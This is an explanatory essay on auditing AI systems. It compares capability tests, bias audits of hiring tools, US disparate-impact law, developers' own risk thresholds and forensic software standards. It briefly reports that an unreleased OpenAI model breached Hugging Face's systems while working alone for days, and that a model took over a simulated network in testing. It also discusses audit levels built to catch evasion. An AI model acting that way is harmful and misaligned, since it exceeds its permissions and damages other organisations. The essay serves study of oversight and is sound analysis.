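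How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. AISI's ten attempts show that Mythos Preview can take over an undefended simulated network, but not what it would do against alert defenders. The 1,270 portraits in Gender Shades support claims about similar portraits better than claims about police cameras. A New York auditor with complete applicant records can calculate exact ratios, but missing information about sex or race can distort them. METR saw the widest range of evidence, but it also had to accept the most without verifying it.

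METR stated a clear conclusion, that it agreed with Anthropic. An accountant might object that such a positive opinion calls for reasonable assurance, and that METR had taken too much on trust to give it. AISI and Gender Shades reported clear findings but had no agreed level to judge them against. A New York auditor can publish the ratios without saying whether the software discriminates.

### AI Assurance Levels

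Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor took on trust. METR's review belongs at AAL-1, the lowest level. Some contributors to their paper worked at METR, so this rating is not independent.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, over a few weeks or months, by querying it and reading some non-public documents | Most of what the company tells them | Now |
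| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, over months, with partial access to internals, decision records and staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | All company activities, over years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
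| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously, down to its computer chips, with several separate teams and surprise inspections | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to well-funded experts | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels are guesses Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026, assuming major investment began soon. Their equally rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

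Suppose a company says it tested a model properly before releasing it. At AAL-1, auditors read the company's account, interview a few key staff and run some tests of their own. They may notice a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents, but would probably miss a gap between its documents and what staff actually did. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests, read the records of the release decision, and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They can then catch carelessness and selective reporting of favorable results, but not a model the company has kept secret.

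At AAL-3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them and track its use of computing power, which should expose any large undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, they assume the company may be trying hard to cheat. They inspect hardware, sometimes destroying samples to look for tampering, and the company's systems keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control and think it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

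METR's review is an unusual example of AAL-1, the lowest level. A typical audit at that level includes fresh tests of the model, whereas METR mostly examined documents and answers. METR had measured how long a task Anthropic's models could complete, but not for this review. It did read some internal material that testers who only query a model would never see. The review still ranks at the lowest level because METR had to accept so much from Anthropic without checking. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit in some other fields.

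### Is a capability test an audit?

Brundage and colleagues list tests for dangerous capabilities as one of the methods an auditor uses. Their definitions support an argument that such a test is evidence for an audit and not an audit in itself:

1. An audit gives people grounds to believe that a claim is true or that someone has met a standard.
2. A capability test measures what one version of a model did under one set of conditions.
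3. To get from that measurement to a judgement about a claim or standard, an auditor needs facts that the test doesn't supply.
4. A capability test is therefore part of the evidence for an audit.

The first premise is a choice about how to use a word, although it matches accountants' usage. The third premise has the most practical support. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. The company may have a riskier model that nobody tested, or it may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, while strong safeguards may keep a dangerous model from causing harm. If the company stores a model's weights carelessly, a thief can run the model without the public product's safeguards.

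AISI's test has the same limits. Suppose Anthropic claimed that its safeguards stop customers from using Mythos Preview to attack companies. AISI's result would show why safeguards matter, but an auditor would still have to test them, find out who could get around them, and check that they were switched on.

Published reports often omit the facts that readers need for this step. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. Only 7 disclosed the access, computing power or time that the evaluators had. Only 3 described how the developer chose the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details tended to concern people hired for comparison with the model. None explained what changes would make the results obsolete. The paper scored only how fully the evaluators reported their work, so some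 of the tests may have been better than the reports suggest.

The second premise is the weakest. It describes AISI's published test accurately, but a tester could set a standard beforehand, such as "the model must not get past step 10 in any of 20 attempts", and then report whether the model met it. That would be a judgement about a very narrow claim. Brundage and colleagues give a similar example of an AAL-1 conclusion, in which auditors query a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The argument therefore rules out counting a bare score as an audit, but it doesn't rule out every capability test.

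A defender of capability tests can also reject the first premise and use Birhane and colleagues' broader definition. Under that definition, a test would count as an audit if outside testers stated in advance what the model must not be able to do and gave the result to someone with the power to delay the model's release.

Someone defending AISI's test as an audit can add that the accountants' definition also excludes deployment audits, such as Gender Shades and a New York bias audit that ends with a table of ratios. An algorithmic-accountability group can't consistently use that definition to dismiss AISI's test and still call Gender Shades an audit.

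This reply is convincing about capability tests in general, but less so about AISI's. AISI was independent of Anthropic and named the model, but it published no expectation for Mythos Preview to meet, and it addressed its advice to the owners of vulnerable networks. Even under the broader definition, its testing would have counted as an audit only if AISI had said what the model should not be able to do and who would have to act if it could.

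## The thing audited: model, deployed system or company

AISI tested a model, New York's bias auditors examine deployed hiring systems, and METR reviewed a company's argument about the risk from its own models. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A deployed system is a model plus everything around it in a particular use, including its instructions, the filters on its answers and the staff who act on the results. A company usually has many models and systems, some never released, as well as the computers that run them and the people who decide what to do with them. "Company" can mean the organisation that builds a model or the one that uses it, and these are often different.

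### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed separate audits for the company, the model and the deployed system. In a governance audit, auditors examine the developer's procedures, responsibilities and quality controls. In a model audit, they test the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it. In an application audit, they examine a product built on the model, before launch and while people are using it.

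Each layer suits different risks. Governance auditors can check the licence terms and access controls that make misuse harder, and how the developer collected its training text, which may contain personal data. Model auditors can measure how well the model performs, how it handles unexpected input, how easily someone can extract private data from it, and how truthful it is. One truthfulness test has 817 questions on 38 subjects, but Mökander and colleagues warn that even a model with a strong score may not be truthful in a specialised field. Their examples of what to measure, written shortly before the release of GPT-4, don't include hacking ability, but the list is open-ended and a dangerous-capability evaluation would belong in the model layer.

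They place discrimination mainly in the application layer, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. A model auditor may find a cause of discrimination, such as training data that reflects past injustice, but be unable to say who will lose a job because of it.

Findings from each layer are supposed to be used in the others. The application auditor uses the model auditor's report on the model's weaknesses to decide what to check, and records of harm from the application go back to the developer. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for developers but use application audits more selectively. They considered governance audits of companies that build on other firms' models, but thought there were too many such companies for this to be practical. Algorithmic-accountability groups would probably reverse these priorities.

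### The case for the deployed system

Computer scientists often describe a component only by its inputs and outputs, which they call abstraction. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this doesn't work for fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as employment and criminal justice, not of the tools inside them. They call treating software as fair or unfair apart from its setting an "abstraction error" and describe five traps that follow from it.

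"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" uses the term "framing trap" for leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. Its example is software that scores defendants on their risk of missing a court date, to help a judge decide whom to release before trial. Suppose the software recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for one group, but in the other they detain 15 of the 60 whom the software would release. The release rates are then 60% and 45%, a ratio of 0.75, but an auditor who tested only the software would find no gap.

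The portability and ripple effect traps also bear on the choice of what to audit. People fall into the portability trap when they move software to a setting it wasn't designed for, which may be just the next court district. They fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and their reaction may change as they get used to it. The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. The solutionism trap is never asking whether the problem needs software, and critics raise the same objection to facial recognition even when it works equally well on everyone.

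Selbst and colleagues argued from examples and did not measure how often these errors occur. Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona's public employment agency supplies some measurements. The agency's process has seven stages:

1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
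5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and hires.

The data covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Galdón-Clavell calculated impact ratios at different stages, tested whether chance could explain the gaps, and repeated the comparison within salary bands, contract types and age groups. The audit also compared the agency's candidates with the city's labour force.

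Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the overall result looked fair, but the audit found four problems besides the gap in shortlisting for full-time jobs. For jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency matched women to vacancies with lower pay than men's. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

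Galdón-Clavell goes too far in presenting these five findings as what a model-only audit would have missed, because overall hiring by gender is not a test of a model. TalentClue's matching method is secret, so nobody knows what an evaluation of it would have found. The hiring figure is also doubtful, since the agency does not systematically record what employers did with its shortlists. A simple check of shortlisting would have shown a disparity in the first year. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.7 between the two rates. By 2022 the gap had narrowed to 1.3 points.

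The paper also suggests that an audit of the kind New York requires would have cleared the system, but New York would probably not have required one. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the city's law, the requirement covers only people who have applied for a specific position, not searches of a CV bank. Barcelona's analysts were searching a database of registered jobseekers.

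The audit also cannot establish what caused the gaps, because the records lacked candidates' qualifications and 24% of them lacked gender. The missing older candidates may even result from how someone cut or cleaned the data. But the audit did find that analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, and that the agency kept no record of when they did so. The auditors could learn this only by examining how the agency worked, not by testing TalentClue's software.

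### The case for the company

Brundage and colleagues also use the phrase "abstraction error", but they use it to mean the mistake of judging a whole developer by one of its parts. Besides its flagship product, a developer may run preview versions for partners, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than anything it sells.

One argument is that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, so an auditor has to understand all three. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may be training or running a model that the auditor has never heard of. It may also not know what its own staff are doing, which is a separate worry. Governance covers who approves a release, how the company responds to incidents, and the incentives of the people who wrote its safety documents. An auditor who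 knows these things can judge how far to trust the documents.

The argument is strongest for models that no customer uses, because staff may still use them inside the company and thieves may copy them. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property related to AI research stolen. A deployment audit can't address this risk because an unreleased model has no applicants or customers whose outcomes an auditor could count.

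A company-wide audit reaches a less precise conclusion than an audit of a single system. Anyone with the records can check the claim that "the software selected group B at two-thirds of group A's rate". A claim such as "the company manages its risks well" combines many findings of different kinds, and Brundage and colleagues say researchers still need to develop a standard framework for combining them. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Their descriptions of these categories don't mention discrimination. Unequal hiring could perhaps count as unintended behaviour, but the records that would show it usually belong to employers.

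Company-level audits could still help with discrimination. The companies named in Gender Shades quickly improved their products after it came out, which Mökander and colleagues take as a sign that inadequate risk management had caused the problem. If they are right, an auditor who had asked those companies how they tested their software might have noticed that the testing was inadequate before anyone found the disparities in the results.

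Brundage and colleagues leave companies that only deploy other firms' models to separate assessments, but say that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying frontier model. That is reasonable for a claim that a product is secure but less convincing for a claim about discrimination, because an employer's records can show that it turned away more women than men whether or not anyone has examined the model.

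Algorithmic-accountability auditors look at organisations too. Radiya-Dixit audited how police forces drew up watchlists and who could veto a project, and Galdón-Clavell examined an agency's working methods. Both communities have therefore extended audits from software to organisations, but the frontier-safety community means the organisation that builds the model, while the algorithmic-accountability community usually means the one that uses it.

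### The case for the base model

Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors should examine models as well as finished products, because developers are responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages they control. They reject the objection that only products should be audited because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Auditing the model is also efficient. Suppose 200 employers use screening products built on one model that marks down CVs showing a career break. One audit of the model could find this, and the developer could then fix it for every employer. If each employer commissioned its own audit instead, many would have too few applicants to distinguish the effect from chance, and perhaps none would trace it to the model.

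A flaw in a model can affect each product differently. If a model penalises career breaks, one company's instructions may tell it to ignore them, while another's may make the problem worse. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing a model on many possible uses and combining the results, but the auditor then has to guess which uses will matter. They also note that biased training data can sometimes help a model recognise and avoid bias, so a fault in the data doesn't always make the product faulty.

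Certifying a model as fair also risks what Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap, in which people reuse code that engineers have labelled "fair" in new settings without checking whether the label still applies. A model audit is therefore better at finding a flaw shared by the products built on the model than at showing that those products are fair.

### Who would audit a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model?

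Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A software vendor writes instructions that make the model score CVs, and an employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Several things could go wrong:

| Problem | Where it starts | What an auditor would need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives lower scores to CVs with certain names | Developer | The model, using pairs of CVs that differ only in the name |
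| The instructions reward unbroken employment, which disadvantages many parents | Vendor | The screening product |
| Recruiters overrule low scores more often for one group | Employer | The employer's records, from application to job offer |
| An update to the model changes the scores | Developer | The screening product, again after the update |
| A thief copies the model and uses it for fraud | Developer | The developer's security |

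Under the three-layer scheme, auditors would examine the developer, its model and the screening product. The application auditor would first ask whether the use is lawful and whether the developer intended the model for it, since an unlawful product is unacceptable however well it performs. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the developer. Their proposal would cover the vendor only if it significantly extended the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, and writing instructions for scoring CVs would hardly do that.

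The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection makes the employer responsible for ensuring that a bias audit has taken place. The vendor may commission the audit but does not have to. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the employer has this duty only if it relies on the score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors needs no audit.

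None of these parties can see the whole process. The employer can count whom it interviewed but can't inspect the model, which was also the Barcelona agency's position with TalentClue. The developer can test the model but doesn't have the employer's records. A sensible division of responsibility would make the employer answer for outcomes, the vendor for its instructions, and the developer for disclosing the model's known weaknesses and any updates. If there is money for only one audit and the concern is discrimination, the employer's records are the best thing to audit, because faults in the model, the instructions and the recruiters' decisions can all affect them, although they wouldn't show whether someone could steal the model.

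### Two employers in one audit

Even auditors who agree to examine a deployed system can define it too broadly. Suppose two employers use the same screening tool:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Employer 2 | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 (40%) | 65 of 200 (32.5%) | 0.81 |

The pooled ratio is 0.81, just above the 0.80 benchmark, although employer 2 selected group B at half the rate of group A. Pooling also makes the gap look more like chance. If the two groups had equal prospects, a gap as large as employer 2's would occur less than one time in fifty, and a gap as large as the pooled one more than one time in ten. The pooled ratio correctly describes the tool's combined results, but not how group B applicants fared at employer 2.

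New York's 2023 rule allows this kind of pooling. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' records if it has given the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. Employer 2 could give the auditor its figures and publish the ratio of 0.81. In one of the rule's examples, an employer with three years of statistically significant data may still choose a pooled audit if it gives the auditor that data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adds that the employers need not be hiring for the same type of job. The published summary must explain where the data came from, but the department does not list separate results for each employer as a required part of it.

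Pooling records helps when a small employer has too few applicants for a meaningful ratio, and it may reveal a weakness in the tool that is visible only across many employers. An auditor could keep these benefits by reporting the pooled ratio alongside a separate one for every employer with enough applicants. The city's requirements are a minimum, so they allow this. Employer 2 remains subject to discrimination law whatever its audit summary says, but a rejected applicant who saw only the pooled ratio would have little reason to suspect a problem.

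## The standard applied: discrimination law or developers' thresholds

Employer 2 in the last example selected group B at half the rate of group A. An auditor can calculate that ratio without any standard, but needs one to say whether the employer did something wrong. For hiring in the United States, the main standard is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An auditor who tests an unreleased model's hacking ability often has no standard except a threshold that the model's developer wrote.

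### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and the person who complains must prove intent. An employer does this if it sets its screening software to mark down women, or if its recruiters overrule low scores only for white applicants.

Disparate impact needs no intent. It occurs when a rule that looks neutral excludes one group more than another and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passes in two general aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black candidates than white ones, and the company had not shown that they had anything to do with the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has up to three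 steps:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer can answer with the business-necessity defence, by proving that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

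A bias audit like New York's produces evidence only for the first step. The second step would require checking whether people with high scores do the job better, and the third would require checking whether another tool would select equally good staff with a smaller gap.

### Why a ratio below 0.8 is not itself a violation

Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This benchmark, also called the four-fifths guideline, is a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, and it does not appear in Title VII.

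Suppose a fire department makes applicants drag a heavy dummy out of a building, and women pass at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.5. The test is still lawful if the department can show that firefighters need this strength and nobody can offer an equally useful test that excludes fewer women. A low ratio may also be due to chance when there are few applicants.

A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact either. If 10,000 people in each of two groups apply, and the employer selects 50% of one group and 45% of the other, the ratio is 0.9. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large among so many people, and the guidelines allow agencies to treat smaller differences as adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

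An employer cannot defend a discriminatory step in a selection process by showing that the final results were fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, against 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate than white ones. The Supreme Court held that candidates eliminated by the test could still bring a claim. An auditor who reports only final hiring rates, which looked fair at Barcelona's employment agency, could miss this kind of violation.

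The law also limits how an employer can fix a low ratio. Title VII prohibits different cutoff scores for different races. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results over their racial disparities, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.7 therefore can't simply recommend adding points to one group's scores.

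### Federal enforcement since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give such cases low priority. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under Title VII, would close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money.

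None of this repealed the provision in Title VII itself, because an executive order cannot amend a statute. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to proceed together, at a preliminary stage, with a disparate-impact claim over Workday's screening software. That claim was brought under a separate statute on age discrimination, and the decision did not settle whether the software discriminates.

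A ratio of 0.5 has the same legal meaning for an auditor as it had in 2024. But an applicant who sees that ratio can no longer count on a federal agency to demand the employer's records, and will probably need a lawyer and a statistician to pursue the matter.

### How OpenAI sets and applies a threshold

Frontier developers set capability thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A danger must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. Discrimination in hiring would fail that test because employers already discriminated without AI. OpenAI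 says it deals with lesser harms elsewhere.

Each category has two thresholds. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

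A model that crosses the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may therefore still release such a model, but it must first write that additional standard and meet it.

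OpenAI's decision starts with automated tests, and the company sets in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. These scores are closer to a fixed pass mark than anything in AISI's published test of Mythos Preview. But they only inform a broader judgement by the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

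### The first Critical model

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the threshold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, with stronger protections against harmful hacking (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

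An auditor could check this release against the 2025 framework, but would first have to find the Critical standard, because the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High models. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it designated Astra. The auditor would also have to decide what "halt further development" requires. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a halt.

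### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next "AI Safety Level", a set of safeguards modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic moved to the third level in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions. Anthropic had pledged to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

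Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for future safeguards and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic still sets capability thresholds and judges whether its own models have crossed them.

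OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Under Title VII, by contrast, an employer whose test excludes too many Black applicants can't defend it by showing that another company uses a worse one.

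### An audit against the company's own rules

If a company writes its own rules, an auditor may only confirm that it obeyed weak ones. An auditor could have found Anthropic fully compliant in January 2026 and again in March, although Anthropic promised less in March. OpenAI has also revised its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it operated the framework. It also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers.

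Khlaaf and West (2025) make a broader criticism about what a safety threshold is in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, though they write mainly about military uses of AI. In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a particular use of a technology, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave the decision to others. OpenAI's chief executive can accept the remaining risk of a Critical model on everyone's behalf, which is the kind of decision Starr thought technical experts should not make.

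Khlaaf and West also think that developers have weakened the safety-engineering terms they have adopted. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use, and it should show that the system meets a target set in advance. They object that Google DeepMind's policy uses safety cases to produce the target. They also object to undefined words such as "catastrophe". They reject tests of general capability because safety depends on where people use a system. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

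For comparison, Khlaaf and West cite Safety Integrity Levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when someone needs it. Level 2 allows between one failure in 100 uses and one in 1,000, and level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a filter against hacking requests met even the loosest limit for level 2, a developer would need about 300 test requests in a row without a failure. The loosest limit for level 4 would require about 30,000. The result would hold only if real requests resembled the test requests. Attackers keep rewording a request until something works, so a filter's failure rate is much less stable than a valve's. Engineering standards are therefore hard to apply to a chatbot that anyone can use. Khlaaf and West could reply that developers should restrict the model to uses that somebody can assess.

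Part of their case is weaker now. In 2025 they said that many of the dangers developers test for were speculative. Since then, AISI has watched a model take over a simulated company network, and Axios has reported that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their point about who should decide how much risk is tolerable still holds if the danger is real, and is then more pressing.

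### What an auditor can do with published commitments

Those who defend auditing companies against their own policies can reply that nobody has yet agreed on an external standard for these risks. Khlaaf and West concede that setting acceptable limits can take years or decades. A legislature could set them, and the FRONTIER Act's phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk" implies that someone must, but companies release new models every few months. In the meantime, an auditor can at least hold a company to its published policies.

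A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model rated High for cybersecurity, shows how far such checking can go. In February 2026, outside experts claimed that OpenAI had released the model without required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that its framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The framework's 2025 text supports both sides. It lists the safeguards for High models without that condition, but the neighbouring description of the risk includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The models in the Hugging Face breach reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI would find it harder to make the same argument about them.

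Outsiders could raise the complaint only because OpenAI had published its commitment, and that is good evidence for the reply. But they couldn't settle the complaint, because the commitment was worded too loosely. An accountant would call the criteria unsuitable, since two competent auditors could read them and reach opposite conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors apply regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's policy, and would let them choose their own measurements and criteria instead of approving the company's. This partly answers the objection about weak rules, since an auditor could report that a company had kept its promise but that the promise was weak. It doesn't satisfy Khlaaf and West, because auditors have no more democratic authority than developers to decide what risk the public should bear.

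OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared thresholds, beyond which a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before continuing. The company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would make models easier to compare, but it doesn't show where or how people will use them, so it is open to Khlaaf and West's complaint about general tests.

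### Compliance with an outside standard

A standard that an outside body writes can fail too. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret samples containing several people's DNA, such as a sample from a gun that more than one person touched. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA evidence fits two explanations, such as that the suspect's DNA is in the mixture or that it is not. A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases, and Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits.

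A standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences developed the standard, ASB 018, under a process meant to give different interests a fair say. The standard is partly meant to make laboratories find out which kinds of sample the software can't handle reliably, so that they don't use it on those. Jin and colleagues examined five published audits of the program STRmix. All five complied with a permissive reading of the standard, but none used the software's failures to rule out any kind of sample.

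Only the Maryland State Police audit claimed to comply. In its tests the software wrongly included up to 1.3% of people who had not contributed to a sample, and wrongly excluded up to 16% of those who had. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had never stated what error rates it expected. It also gave the software the true number of contributors to each sample, which an analyst must estimate in real cases. When New York City's laboratory tested the software with analysts' estimates, the analysts had guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, which caused some of the software's errors.

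The standard's wording allows all this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they can do without measuring much. The standard defines validation as a check against "predetermined specifications" but does not require anyone to write them down. Three of the five audits predate the standard, so those laboratories could apparently have complied without changing anything.

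One federal court treated compliance with this and other standards as a reason to admit the software's results. Other courts have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. A defendant can make that argument only if the laboratory has set a range.

The study has limitations. Jin and colleagues found only five audits in the public repository they searched, while the creators of STRmix say 91 US laboratories use it. The researchers read the standard as generously as they could, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. Still, it is on record that the limits are missing, and a stricter reading of the standard would not supply them.

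OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has the same weakness as the forensic standard's "address" and "consider". Jin and colleagues recommend that standards require the audited organisation to commit, before testing, to a result that would count as failure. A developer could do this now and still write its own thresholds. Jin and colleagues also want people other than a standard's users to help write it, including defence lawyers for forensic standards. Khlaaf and West want something similar for AI.

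### Law and company policy compared

| | US disparate-impact law | Developers' capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Congress and the courts, with guidelines from federal agencies | The developer |
| How it changes | New statutes and court rulings; a president can change federal enforcement priorities much faster | The developer revises its policy when it chooses |
| Who can enforce it | Courts, on a claim by an applicant or a public agency | Mainly the developer's own leadership and board, with some state enforcement |
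| Whether an injured person can invoke it | Yes | Not directly |

Some of these company policies now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from developers that don't follow theirs. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document applies relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. An auditor would therefore need to establish which of OpenAI's promises a regulator could enforce.

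The difference matters most to people who have been harmed. Suppose a bias audit shows that a screening tool selected older women at half the rate of everyone else. An older woman it rejected can use that figure in court, and the employer must then justify the tool or stop using it. Suppose instead that criminals use a new model to shut down a hospital, and an audit shows that the developer had ignored its own Critical threshold. A patient could sue for negligence and use the audit as evidence of carelessness. But the threshold is a promise the developer made about its own conduct, and a court would not have to treat breaking it as a wrong against the patient.

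## Measured harm and predicted risk

An auditor could calculate the ratio for older women in that example only because the tool had already turned people away. Deployment auditors estimate harm that has already happened, but pre-release testers have to predict it, because people need to know whether a model can shut down hospitals before it does so.

### What each inference needs

To estimate past harm, an auditor needs records that cover everyone the system judged, or a fair sample of them, and that include enough people to tell a real gap from a chance one. The recorded outcome must mean what the auditor takes it to mean. To attribute a gap to the software, the auditor also needs a comparison, such as the decisions staff made before they had it. Anyone who uses last year's ratio to justify keeping the software next year is making a prediction, which holds only if the software, the applicants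 and the recruiters stay much the same.

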